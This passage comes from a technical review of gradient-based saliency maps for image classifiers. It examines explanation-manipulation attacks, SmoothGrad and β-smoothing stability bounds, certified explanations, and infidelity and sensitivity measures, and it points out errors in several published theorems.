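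In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images to produce saliency maps they had chosen in advance. Their procedure minimizes a sum of two errors: the difference between the current and target maps, and the difference between the network's current and original outputs. They tested it on a VGG-16 classifier, using 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. In one case, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

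The geometry in their title is the shape of the surface formed by all inputs with the same score. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, and an attack that preserves the score moves along it, so the gradient can turn quickly during the attack only if the surface bends sharply. The surface's maximum curvature equals the largest curvature of the score along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient.

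Curvature along the gradient does not help the attacker, because moving in that direction changes the score. Singla and colleagues found that when a prediction is confident, almost all the curvature from the softmax is in this direction. Attacks on confident ReLU classifiers therefore probably work mainly by crossing kinks, the points where ReLUs switch on or off.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the raw map is correct before and after an attack, because it shows the network's true sensitivity at each input. The instability is in the network, so a method can produce a steadier map of the same network only by measuring something other than the derivative at one point.

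### A well-behaved score with an unstable map

The score S(x) = G|x| never changes faster than G, but its slope jumps from −G to G at zero. Two inputs on either side of zero have maps that differ by 2G, however close they are, so no λ works for the raw map. The same is true at the kinks of any ReLU network. For a given ReLU network, the change in the map is still bounded, because the class scores have a finite number of gradients and no two of them differ by more than twice the length of the longest. Sarpong and Commey's claim that an attack can make the change arbitrarily large is therefore too strong for a given ReLU network.

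The example contradicts Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues, which states that if the score changes at a rate of at most L near an input, then λ for the raw map is at most of order L. Their appendix picks the point x* where the ratio of map change to distance is largest. The two gradients differ by at most 2L, which gives

λ ≤ 2L/‖x − x*‖

This inequality is correct, but the distance in the denominator can be arbitrarily small, so λ need not be of order L. The proof also uses a lemma that requires a continuous gradient, which G|x| does not have. The theorem would still be false with that requirement added, because the earlier sine wave sin(ωx)/ω has a continuous slope and L = 1 for every ω, but its slope changes at a rate of up to ω.

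Wang and colleagues use the theorem to find a noise level above which the upper bound on λ is lower for SmoothGrad than for the raw map. This doesn't prove that SmoothGrad's λ itself is lower. The comparison is simpler for ReLU networks, because the raw map has no finite global λ and SmoothGrad does.

### Two bounds for SmoothGrad

When the input moves slightly, the distribution of its noisy copies moves with it. The old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the average gradients over them are similar. Two theorems use this overlap to give a value for λ in the limit of many copies.

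Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues assumes that the score never exceeds F in size and gives λ ≤ 2F/σ². The proof differentiates the bell curve twice and leaves the network alone. If ε_u is the component of the noise in some direction u, the curvature of S_σ in that direction is

average of (ε_u² − σ²) S(x + ε) / σ⁴

The score contributes at most F. The terms ε_u² and σ² each contribute at most σ² on average, so the total is at most 2Fσ²/σ⁴ = 2F/σ². The theorem is correct but loose, because the average size of the difference ε_u² − σ² is only 0.97σ², which gives a bound of 0.97F/σ². Class scores before the softmax usually have no maximum over all possible inputs, so the theorem is mainly useful for probabilities. Subtracting 0.5 from a probability leaves its gradient unchanged, so F can be 0.5.

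Agarwal and colleagues assume instead that the gradient is never longer than G, and state that λ = G/(2σ). This value is too small for the score G|x|, whose smoothed slope is G times the share of noisy copies above zero minus the share below. With G = 1 and σ = 0.2, the smoothed slope rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.38 at x = 0.1, but the theorem allows a change of at most 0.25 over that distance. At zero, the smoothed slope changes at a rate of 0.80G/σ, which is larger than G/(2σ).

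The error is a missing factor of 2 in their appendix. The average gradient changes by at most G times the integral of |p − q|, where p and q are the densities of the two noise clouds. Lemma 5 sets this integral equal to the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. But the next step of the proof requires the convention in which that distance is half the integral. Restoring the factor gives λ = G/σ, which is valid. The correction doesn't affect the conclusions about how λ depends on G and σ, or that it doesn't depend on the number of features.

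The best possible constant is √(2/π), or about 0.80, as in the example. *GREAT Score* (2023), a paper about classifier robustness, includes a lemma with the same constant for functions with values between 0 and 1, which follows from Stein's lemma. The argument also works for values between −1 and 1, so it applies to the gradient's component in any direction, divided by G.

The bound by Wang and colleagues does not apply to the score G|x|, because the score grows without limit. If the score is capped at a height F, their theorem applies, and the map's rate of change at zero is less than a fifth of the bound at any noise level.

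With the best constants, the gradient bound 0.80G/σ is lower than the output bound 0.97F/σ² when σ is below about 1.2F/G, and higher when σ is above that. Doubling σ therefore halves the guaranteed λ when σ is small and quarters it when σ is large.

### How far the guarantee reaches

No averaged gradient can be longer than G, so a SmoothGrad map can never change by more than 2G. The gradient bound reaches 2G at a distance of 2.5σ, so it is informative only at shorter distances. With σ = 0.2 on pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical setting for ImageNet, this limit is 0.5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 color image, a distance of 0.5 changes each value by a third of one gray level. An attack that changes every value by 8 gray levels moves the image about 24 times as far.

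The bounds limit the absolute change in the map, but smoothing also shrinks the map itself. For the sine wave, averaging reduces the slope's peak and its rate of change by the same factor, so the map is no steadier relative to its size. Smoothing improves relative stability when it removes fast fluctuations and leaves slow ones. For the earlier mixture of a slow and a fast wave, with slope cos(x) + cos(10x), noise with σ = 0.5 lowers the peak from 2 to 0.88 and the greatest rate of change from about 11 to 0.88. Experiments on attacks mostly use measures that ignore the map's overall size, so they test for this relative improvement.

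### Softplus in place of noise

Replacing each ReLU with softplus also makes the gradient continuous, and Dombrowski and colleagues show that the resulting gradient resembles SmoothGrad. Their argument starts from one ReLU unit, whose average slope under symmetric noise is the cumulative distribution of that noise (the cumulative normal distribution if the noise is Gaussian).

The slope of softplus, 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), is the cumulative distribution of logistic noise, which has a bell-shaped density with somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian. Averaging the slope of a ReLU over logistic noise therefore gives exactly the slope of softplus. To match Gaussian noise approximately, Dombrowski and colleagues set σ to about 1.74/β. For the earlier ReLU unit, with x = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, this gives β = 8.7 and a softplus slope of 0.70, compared with 0.69 for SmoothGrad.

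Their Theorem 2 extends the result to a unit with a list of weights w and independent logistic noise in every feature, but the proof has a gap. It rotates the coordinates so that one axis points along w, then treats the noise along that axis as logistic. A weighted sum of independent logistic variables is not logistic, although Gaussian noise does keep its shape under rotation. The theorem is therefore exact only if w has a single nonzero entry. With many weights of similar size, the sum is close to Gaussian, so the comparison with SmoothGrad remains a good approximation. The theorem covers one layer, and for deeper networks Dombrowski and colleagues rely on the observation that the two kinds of map look alike.

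β-smoothing computes the explanation using softplus units with β around 1 and leaves the network's predictions unchanged. With these units, the direction of the gradient provably changes along the surface of equal score at a rate of at most βC, where C depends on the weights and on how short the gradient becomes. A smaller β therefore lowers the bound on how much an attack can change the map.

Lowering β in β-smoothing restored the original explanations of images that had already been manipulated, and increasing σ in SmoothGrad had the same effect. In 100 targeted attacks on each kind of smoothed map, the altered maps resembled their targets less than they did in attacks on unsmoothed maps. β-smoothing and SmoothGrad, here with 10 noisy copies, resisted about equally well, but SmoothGrad takes one pass through the network per copy, while β-smoothing takes only one in total. The comparison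 with unsmoothed maps may overstate how well β-smoothing resists attack, because for most methods the attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for 500 steps or fewer, compared with 1,500 on the originals.

### Attacks on smoothed maps

Wang and colleagues attacked raw maps, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on three datasets. They used a ResNet-20 for 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and Flower, and a ResNet-50 for 1,000 images from ImageNet. SmoothGrad used 50 noisy copies of each image, with noise of 10% of the pixel range on the two smaller datasets and 20% on ImageNet. They also tested Uniform Gradient, which draws the noise from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian one. Before comparing maps, they multiplied each by the input, except for Integrated Gradients, which already includes a similar factor.

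Each attack could change a pixel value by up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 gray levels, and the paper reports the area under the curve across these four limits. Dividing by the width of the range turns the areas into averages. The table gives them for an attack that aims to demote the most salient pixels. A high rank correlation and a low cosine distance, which measures the difference in direction, both mean that the map survived well:

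| | Raw map | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rank correlation | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, cosine distance | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Flower, rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Flower, cosine distance | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, rank correlation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, cosine distance | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

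On ImageNet, both kinds of noise clearly helped, and SmoothGrad halved the cosine distance. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad made little difference to the cosine distance and lowered the rank correlation. The targeted attack by Dombrowski and colleagues gave similar results. For Uniform Gradient on CIFAR-10, the most salient pixels before and after the attack overlapped by 98%. This is hard to reconcile with its other scores on the same images, which are close to the raw map's.

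Wang and colleagues observe that SmoothGrad does better on small images and Uniform Gradient on large ones, and suggest studying the role of dimension. A simpler explanation is that the two methods used very different amounts of noise on the small images. Uniform Gradient's noise changed pixel values by at most 4 gray levels in either direction, while SmoothGrad's Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of around 25. The noise levels were much more similar on the large ImageNet images.

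They also used 200 ImageNet images to test whether an attack aimed at the raw map transfers to other methods. After an attack that shifted the raw map's center of mass, the average cosine distance was 0.34 for the raw map, 0.26 for Integrated Gradients, 0.16 for SmoothGrad and 0.14 for Uniform Gradient. So the attack transferred more to Integrated Gradients than to the two methods that add noise.

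For SmoothGrad, the transferred attack did as much harm as the direct one, with a distance of 0.16 in both cases. Either the direct attack, which ran for 50 steps, was weak, or much of the distance has another source, possibly sampling error. If the variances in a VarGrad map add up to ten times the squared length of the average map, two SmoothGrad maps of the same image, each averaged over 50 new noisy copies, would have a cosine distance of about 0.17 without any attack. Comparing repeated maps of unaltered images would separate the effect of sampling error from that of the attack.

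Sampling error also dominates the differences measured by Agarwal and colleagues. They trained small networks with smooth activations on simulated data, company accounts used to predict bankruptcy, and online shopping records. Around each test input they drew 10 neighbors, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature, and recorded the largest difference between the input's explanation and a neighbor's. With σ = 1, the average of these differences fell towards zero as the number of copies grew, and leveled off at about 200 copies for SmoothGrad. C-LIME needed more copies and remained less stable.

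A smaller σ gave stable maps with fewer copies, although the theorem predicts less stability for small σ. These results are compatible because the theorem describes the limit of many copies, while for a fixed number of copies, less noise also means less sampling error. The plots show that SmoothGrad becomes stable with enough copies, but they compare it only with C-LIME. Without a comparison to the raw gradient, they don't show whether noise made the explanations more stable.

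### Making the network itself smoother

If the network itself causes the instability, changing the network is the more direct remedy. Wang and colleagues propose Smooth Surface Regularization, which adds the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian to the training objective. They compute this eigenvalue with a formula from Singla and colleagues that leaves out the kinks between linear regions, although attacks probably exploit those kinks. A network can also reduce the penalty just by becoming more confident in its predictions.

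Smooth Surface Regularization still made the maps more stable in the paper's tests on CIFAR-10. Under the same attack as in the table, it reduced the average cosine distance from 0.23 to 0.15 for the raw map and from 0.21 to 0.12 for SmoothGrad. Adversarial training gave 0.18 and 0.16. IG-NORM, an earlier penalty on changes in Integrated Gradients, reached 0.04 for both maps, but its network had a training accuracy of only 49.5%, compared with 81.2% for Smooth Surface Regularization and 82.9% for adversarial training. IG-NORM also took more than twice as long per epoch as Smooth Surface Regularization. Tripling the smoothness penalty in Smooth Surface Regularization reduced training accuracy to 62%.

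On ImageNet, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an average cosine distance of 0.10 for the raw map and 0.07 for SmoothGrad. Even its raw map was more stable than the ordinary network's SmoothGrad map, which had a distance of 0.16. Adversarial training therefore improved stability more than adding noise to the explanation did, but it took much more computation and produced a different network from the one that originally needed explaining.

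*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) aims to reduce the network's curvature without an explicit penalty. For vision transformers, it identifies a different controlling quantity, the entropy of the attention weights (how evenly they are spread). *eXIAA* (2025), which describes an attack that uses images from the runner-up class, cautions that robust predictions do not seem to ensure robust explanations. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) studies a separate property, stability under retraining on different data.

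### Certificates for individual pixels

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) introduced a robustness certificate for Sparsified SmoothGrad, which keeps only the largest entries of each noisy map before averaging. The certificate guarantees a minimum overlap between the most salient pixels before and after any change to the input within a given distance, whereas experiments can show only that particular attacks failed.

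Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. For every noisy copy, they record whether the pixel is among the top K% of the map. If the pixel gets the same answer in more than a share τ of all possible copies, that answer remains the majority answer for every input within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is again the overlap between noise clouds, because moving the input a short way can change a share only so much. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. They use 100 copies and demand high confidence, so in practice nearly 90 of the copies have to agree.

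They applied this to 12 explanation methods and five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. At the level of input pixels, maps from raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation had almost no certified pixels. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the best results. RISE hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the score, while layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network by fixed rules.

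The near-zero result for raw gradients shows that they rarely highlight the same individual pixels across noisy copies of one image, even at a noise level within the usual range for SmoothGrad. It does not mean that their average is unstable. A pixel that is in the top half of the map in 60% of copies gets no certificate, but that 60% is an average over noise, so it changes only gradually as the input changes.

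Anani and colleagues also computed maps at the network's final spatial layer and enlarged them to image size. There, raw gradients and Guided Backpropagation had the highest share of certified pixels, because on a ResNet-18 they produced almost the same grid pattern for every input. In a test with four images of different classes arranged in a square, these stable maps were no better than chance at locating the image of the right class.

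## Faithfulness: what smoothing gains and loses

A map that assigns the same numbers to every input is perfectly stable but contains no information about the network. Stability is therefore useful only if the map is also faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes. Papers disagree about whether smoothing makes maps more faithful. Some experiments find SmoothGrad more faithful than the raw gradient, while other papers count any departure from the raw gradient as an error. Much of the disagreement arises because papers use "faithfulness" to mean either how well a map predicts the effect of sizable changes to the input or how close it is to the derivative at a single point.

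### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed one measure for stability and one for faithfulness. Let Φ be any attribution method. Its max-sensitivity at an input x is the largest change in the map within a radius r:

SENS(Φ, x, r) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Max-sensitivity does not divide by the distance between the inputs, so it stays finite at the kinks of a ReLU network, unlike the Lipschitz constant λ.

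Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts changes in the score. One subtracts a random perturbation I from the input and compares the actual drop in the score with the drop that the map predicts:

INFD(Φ, x) = average of (I·Φ(x) − [S(x) − S(x − I)])²

Here I·Φ(x) multiplies each feature's perturbation by its attribution and adds up the results. The user chooses the distribution of I, so the perturbation can add slight noise, remove a square patch, or replace the whole image with a blank one.

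For the earlier score 3x₁ + x₁x₂² at the input (1, 2), let I be Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A map of zeros has a max-sensitivity of 0 and an infidelity of 18.36. The raw map (7, 4) has an infidelity of 1.234, and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives the map (7.25, 4), which has an infidelity of 1.219. Smoothing lowers infidelity only slightly here because most of the remaining error comes from the score's curvature, which a map of two numbers cannot represent.

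No other map does better than SmoothGrad in this example. Yeh and colleagues derived the map with the lowest possible infidelity for any perturbation:

Φ*(x) = (average of I Iᵀ)⁻¹ × average of I[S(x) − S(x − I)]

When I is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, this is the slope of the best linear fit described earlier, so the optimal map is SmoothGrad with noise level σ and unlimited copies. They also proved that the optimal map approaches the raw gradient if the perturbation instead changes one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which map scores better.

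### Two theorems about smoothing

Let Φ_σ be the average of Φ over noisy copies of the input. Theorem 4.1 of Yeh and colleagues states that

SENS(Φ_σ, x, r) ≤ average of SENS(Φ, x + ε, r)

Moving the input moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the change in the averaged map is the average of the changes in the copies' maps. The length of that average is at most the average length of the changes. No single move can change a copy's map more than the worst move for that copy, so the largest change in the averaged map is at most the average of the largest changes in the copies' maps.

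The theorem bounds the smoothed map's max-sensitivity by the raw map's average max-sensitivity near x, which can be higher than the raw map's max-sensitivity at x itself. For the ReLU unit from before, with x = 0.1, σ = 0.2 and a radius of 0.05, the raw slope is 1 everywhere within the radius, so its max-sensitivity is 0. SmoothGrad falls from 0.69 to 0.60 when the input moves to 0.05, so smoothing raises the max-sensitivity to 0.09. The bound is 0.17, because 17% of the noisy copies lie within 0.05 of the kink, so this increase is consistent with the theorem.

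Theorem 4.2 concerns infidelity:

INFD(Φ_σ, x) ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average of INFD(Φ, x + ε)

Both constants concern using the maps of nearby inputs to predict how the score responds to a perturbation at x. C₂ is the squared error of the averaged map divided by the average squared error of the individual maps. It is at most 1, and it is small when the individual errors have different signs and cancel. C₁ compares how much the score's response varies between nearby inputs with how badly the nearby maps predict it. It is small when the map fluctuates much more than the score's response does. Smoothing is then safe, because the nearby maps all predict roughly the same response.

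The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2 (about 0.71), but the factor in front is positive only when C₁ is below 1/4. At C₁ = 1/2, 1 − 2√C₁ is about −0.41, so the theorem would require an average of squares to be at most a negative number. The proof divides by 1 − 2√C₁ without establishing that it is positive.

Applying the triangle inequality to the errors is a small change to the proof that removes the problem. The denominator becomes (1 − √C₁)², which works for every C₁ below 1 and gives a tighter bound. The result is still weak when C₁ is large. At C₁ = 1/2, the bound guarantees an improvement on the neighborhood's average infidelity only if averaging removes more than 91% of the squared error.

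Yeh and colleagues illustrate the benefit of smoothing with a score of two features, a and b, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At (20, 11.9) the score is 16 and the raw map is (1, 0), so b seems irrelevant. But raising b to 15.9 raises the score to 18. SmoothGrad with very wide noise gives (0.5, 0.5), which predicts the increase of 2 exactly. The raw map is more accurate for small changes. Raising b to 11.95 leaves the score at 16, as the raw map predicts, while SmoothGrad predicts an increase of 0.025.

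### What the measurements found

Yeh and colleagues measured both quantities on classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 50 images per dataset. They smoothed each map over 200 copies with uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel, so their results are for a close variant of SmoothGrad, not the Gaussian version. On MNIST, they tested the maps alone, with a perturbation that replaced the entire digit with noise around a black image. On all three datasets, they also tested maps multiplied by the input, with a perturbation that removed square patches.

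| | Max-sensitivity, raw | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, raw | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, map alone | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, map × input | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, map × input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, map × input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

They rescaled every map to length 1 before measuring sensitivity, so a change of 0.86 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.63 between the two maps, and a change of 0.23 to about 0.97. On MNIST, smoothing made the maps alone much steadier and cut their infidelity by more than half. The gains on the other datasets were smaller. For the raw gradient on CIFAR-10 the sensitivity did not change, and on ImageNet the infidelity hardly did, although the paper says that smoothing improved both measures for every method on every dataset.

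The sensitivity figures are probably too low for all the maps, because Yeh and colleagues looked for the largest change by trying 50 random points around each image, which is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack. The infidelity figures come from large perturbations, which suit a map averaged over a neighborhood, so they don't show that smoothing helps predict the effect of slight changes.

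The experiments also confirm that stability is a poor substitute for faithfulness. On ImageNet, the map designed to minimize infidelity under patch removal had by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but its max-sensitivity was 1.33, higher than the raw gradient's. On MNIST, sensitivity kept falling as the smoothing radius grew from 0.1 to 2, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. With enough smoothing, a map starts to resemble a constant map, which is useless as an explanation.

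A study with 16 people tested whether lower infidelity makes maps more useful. Each image showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network had learned to rely on the picture and another on the caption, and participants had to judge from a map which half a network was using. They were right 47% of the time with the raw gradient, 50% with SmoothGrad, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 88% with the map that minimized infidelity.

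Each participant saw every method twice, once per network, which makes 32 answers per method. The improvement from 47% to 50% is one extra correct answer, and guessing would also give 50%. SmoothGrad had lower infidelity than the raw gradient in this study (0.38 compared with 0.55), but it was no more helpful. The success of the infidelity-optimal map is less surprising given that its perturbation removed either the left or the right half of the image, so the map directly measured what participants were asked to determine.

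Yeh and colleagues also randomized the last layer of a ResNet-50 and compared the maps before and after. A faithful map should change a great deal, so its correlation with the original should be low. Smoothing lowered the average rank correlation from 0.17 to 0.10 when the maps kept their signs, but raised it from 0.57 to 0.62 when they showed absolute values, as many published pictures do. Smoothing therefore made the maps depend more on the network's weights only when the signs were kept.

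### Explaining a substitute for the network

SmoothGrad is the gradient of the smoothed score S_σ, not of the network's own score, so critics object that it explains a surrogate function in place of the network. For example, with σ = 0.5, the scores x and x + 0.1 sin(10x) both have a SmoothGrad value of 1 to five decimal places. The second score is flat at x = 0.314, but its SmoothGrad map does not show this.

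Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues try to quantify the problem in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the network and the surrogate, added up over the data:

G = ∫ ‖∇S(x) − ∇S̃(x)‖² dx

where S̃ is the surrogate. The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition. Because many explanation methods have no explicit surrogate, Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap indirectly, from how much a method changes the graininess of the map. They treat the map as a picture, break it down into waves across the image, and compute

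EF = ∫ ω P(ω) dω

where P(ω) is the power of the waves with spatial frequency ω. This quantity, the expected frequency, is high for grainy maps and low for smooth ones. The estimated gap is the absolute difference between the expected frequencies of the raw map and the map under test.

They computed averages over 1,000 images for a plain convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and for two larger networks pretrained on ImageNet. The values below are in units of 10⁻⁴, and small inconsistencies come from rounding:

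| Network | Raw map | SmoothGrad | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same architecture trained with a smooth activation | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B16, a vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad reduced the expected frequency by 27% on the small ReLU network, but by only 6% on ResNet50 and less than 1% on the transformer. By this measure, the trade-off between clean and faithful maps is serious for some networks and almost absent for others.

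The estimate has a considerable weakness, however, because a picture's power spectrum does not change when the picture is shifted sideways and wrapped around at the edges. Mehrpanah and colleagues regard this as an advantage, but it means that a map's highlights could move from a dog to the wall behind it while the estimated gap stays at zero. A small value shows that two maps are about equally grainy, but they may still highlight different pixels. Integrated Gradients also scored only 0.007 on the ReLU network, although it measures something different from the raw gradient. SmoothGrad doesn't need the indirect estimate, because its map is the surrogate's gradient and can be compared directly with the raw map.

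### Networks with smoother gradients

The convolutional network trained with a smooth activation, softplus with β = 0.9, suggests a way to avoid the conflict. Its raw map was less grainy than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map (0.202 compared with 0.286), and a raw map has no explanation gap. Dombrowski and colleagues swapped softplus into an already trained network to compute the explanation, but this network used softplus throughout training, so the smooth gradient is that of the model being explained.

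To explain why the activation affects graininess, Mehrpanah and colleagues approximate a trained network by a kernel method, which scores an image by its similarity to the training images. If the pixel values along one row of the image cross those along the same row of a training image, and the similarity function has a sharp peak where the values match, the gradient jumps at the crossing. Sharp changes in the network's function therefore become sharp changes across the picture. The argument assumes that neighboring pixels have similar values, and it follows only one training image. However, it gives a reason why roughness in the score should appear as grain in the map, which the series of derivatives and the Gaussian convolution do not.

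In experiments with small networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, expected frequency rose as β increased and softplus approached ReLU, consistent with this account. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images barely affected the fine detail in the maps. This is in tension with Smilkov and colleagues' judgment by eye that such noise made maps cleaner, although the two results come from different networks and measures.

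The results for vision transformers did not match the theory. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained one version with ReLU and another with GELU, the smoother GELU gave slightly grainier raw maps (0.248, compared with 0.239 for ReLU). SmoothGrad changed neither value. Something else in the transformer architecture seems to matter more than the activation.

To make the comparison fair, the main experiments stopped training all the networks at the same modest validation accuracy, 60% on Imagenette. When training continued until accuracy leveled off, the networks with smoother activations ended up less accurate than those with ReLU. The ReLU networks had apparently used some of the fine detail, which weakens the case for treating it all as noise.

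Results from Yeh and colleagues also suggest that smoothing an explanation adds little when the network's gradient is already smooth. On an ordinary MNIST network, smoothing lowered the infidelity of the gradient multiplied by the input from 2.42 to 1.88, but on an adversarially trained one, it lowered infidelity only from 0.36 to 0.35. The comparison within each network is fair, but the difference between 2.42 and 0.36 is hard to interpret. Infidelity depends on the scale of the score, so multiplying a score by 10 multiplies infidelity by 100.

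### Stability when the network is retrained

Saliency maps can also differ greatly between two networks that classify equally well but were trained on different samples of the same kind of data. In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) examined whether smoothing makes the maps of such networks more similar, and how much it reduces fidelity, which they define as closeness to the unsmoothed map.

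In one experiment, two ResNet50 classifiers trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images produced saliency maps for the same 512 test images. Smoothing used 100 noisy copies of each image, with noise of 15% of the pixel range. It raised the structural similarity of the two networks' maps, a score that is 1 for identical pictures, from 0.163 to 0.227. The average overlap between their 500 most salient pixels, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either, doubled from 0.061 to 0.122. The number of shared pixels therefore rose from roughly 57 to 109, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Even after smoothing, nearly four in five of each network's top pixels were not among the other's.

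Smoothing also increased agreement between most pairs of networks with different training recipes or architectures. The exceptions were mostly in structural similarity. For two modern architectures, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, the similarity of the gradient maps stayed at 0.201, although the overlap between their top pixels rose from 0.047 to 0.100.

In a separate measurement, Ye and Farnia varied the noise level on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. More noise steadily reduced the distance between the two networks' maps and increased the distance between each map and its unsmoothed version. Part of the reduction is automatic, because averaging lowers the maps' norms and maps with small norms cannot be far apart. Structural similarity and pixel overlap are better evidence that the maps agree, since they depend much less on the norm.

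Their theorems provide weaker support than the experiments. One bounds how much a raw map can change, on average over the randomness in training, when a single training example changes. For SmoothGrad they multiply this bound by

(q/σ)^(1/(βc + 1))

where q depends on the network's weights, β measures how sharply the training loss curves (it is unrelated to the β of softplus), and c sets the learning rate. The introduction describes the improvement as a factor of 1/σ, but the exponent makes it smaller. If βc is 9, doubling the noise lowers the bound by only 7%. The bound for SmoothGrad is also lower than the one for raw maps only when σ exceeds q. In a ten-layer network whose weight matrices all have norm 1, q is 1/9, so σ must be above 0.11.

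Another result limits the loss of fidelity by bounding the distance between the smoothed and raw maps by Λσ√d, where Λ depends on the weights and d is the number of features. This bound requires a smooth activation. However small σ is, a ReLU unit whose input is barely above zero can have a raw slope of 1 and a SmoothGrad value of about 0.5. The ResNets in the experiments use ReLU, so the evidence that fidelity falls as noise increases comes from the measurements, which the theorem doesn't explain.

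Ye and Farnia make a sensible distinction between two uses of saliency maps. A map meant to explain why a particular network misclassified an image should include that network's quirks, while someone using a network to learn about the world needs features that would still stand out after retraining. As an example of the second use, they cite researchers who used saliency maps to find which part of a retinal photograph is related to anemia. A doctor would learn little about anemia if the highlighted region depended on which patients happened to be in the training set.

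### Faithful to what?

The explanation gap and the fidelity error both measure distance from the raw gradient. By these definitions, no experiment could ever show that smoothing makes a map more faithful, since the raw gradient scores a perfect zero before anyone collects data. Infidelity has no built-in winner until one chooses the perturbation. The ReLU unit at x = 0.1 shows how the result depends on that choice. The table gives the infidelity of its raw slope, 1, and of its SmoothGrad value with σ = 0.2, which is 0.69:

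| Standard deviation of the perturbation | Raw slope | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.000000 | 0.000038 |
| 0.2 | 0.0084 | 0.0046 |

The raw slope and SmoothGrad both describe the unit faithfully, but at different distances from the input. For small perturbations, the raw slope is almost exact, while SmoothGrad underestimates every change by 31%. For larger perturbations, many perturbed inputs cross the kink, and SmoothGrad's error is little more than half that of the raw slope.

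In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) generalize this point. They show that eight popular methods, including the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the network with a simpler function and differ only in the neighborhood they cover and how they measure error. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem that no method is best for every neighborhood. The earlier tests with *SmoothHess*, in which SmoothGrad beat the raw gradient at distances matched to its noise level, are consistent with this result.

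Disagreement over terms makes the literature harder to read. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed mathematical definitions and found that papers use different names for the same property and the same name for different properties. The measures they list under faithfulness include how well an explanation reproduces the model's output and the effect of altering or removing features. They also separate the sensitivity of an explanation from that of the model, since if a network's output changes rapidly with its input, a faithful explanation may have to change rapidly too.

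The raw gradient is not necessarily useful just because it is exact at one point. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common methods of explaining a function at a single input convey nothing new about it unless one already knows that the function is simple or robust. In the earlier sine wave example, the slope of 1 at zero could hold over a wide range or almost none, depending on how fast the wave oscillates. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) suggests that local averages may show meaningful directions more clearly than gradients at a point. A SmoothGrad map at least comes with a stated distance, its noise level, but the average alone does not show how much the gradient varies within that distance. VarGrad measures that variation, so a user learns more about the neighborhood from both maps than from either alone.

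## The noise level and the frequencies it keeps

The noise level σ sets the scale at which SmoothGrad describes a network, so choosing σ means choosing what to explain. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) made this more precise by treating the score as a sum of waves and working out which waves remain after averaging over the noise. Their analysis is correct for SmoothGrad, but their extension of it to SmoothGrad-Squared is wrong, and their rule for choosing σ depends on that extension.

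### Two kinds of frequency

Fourier analysis represents a function as a sum of sine waves. Suppose we change only one pixel of an image, gradually from black to white, and plot the score against that pixel's value. The score has a low frequency if it rises or falls steadily, and a high frequency if it wiggles many times. The wave sin(ωx) has frequency ω and repeats every 2π/ω units of pixel value.

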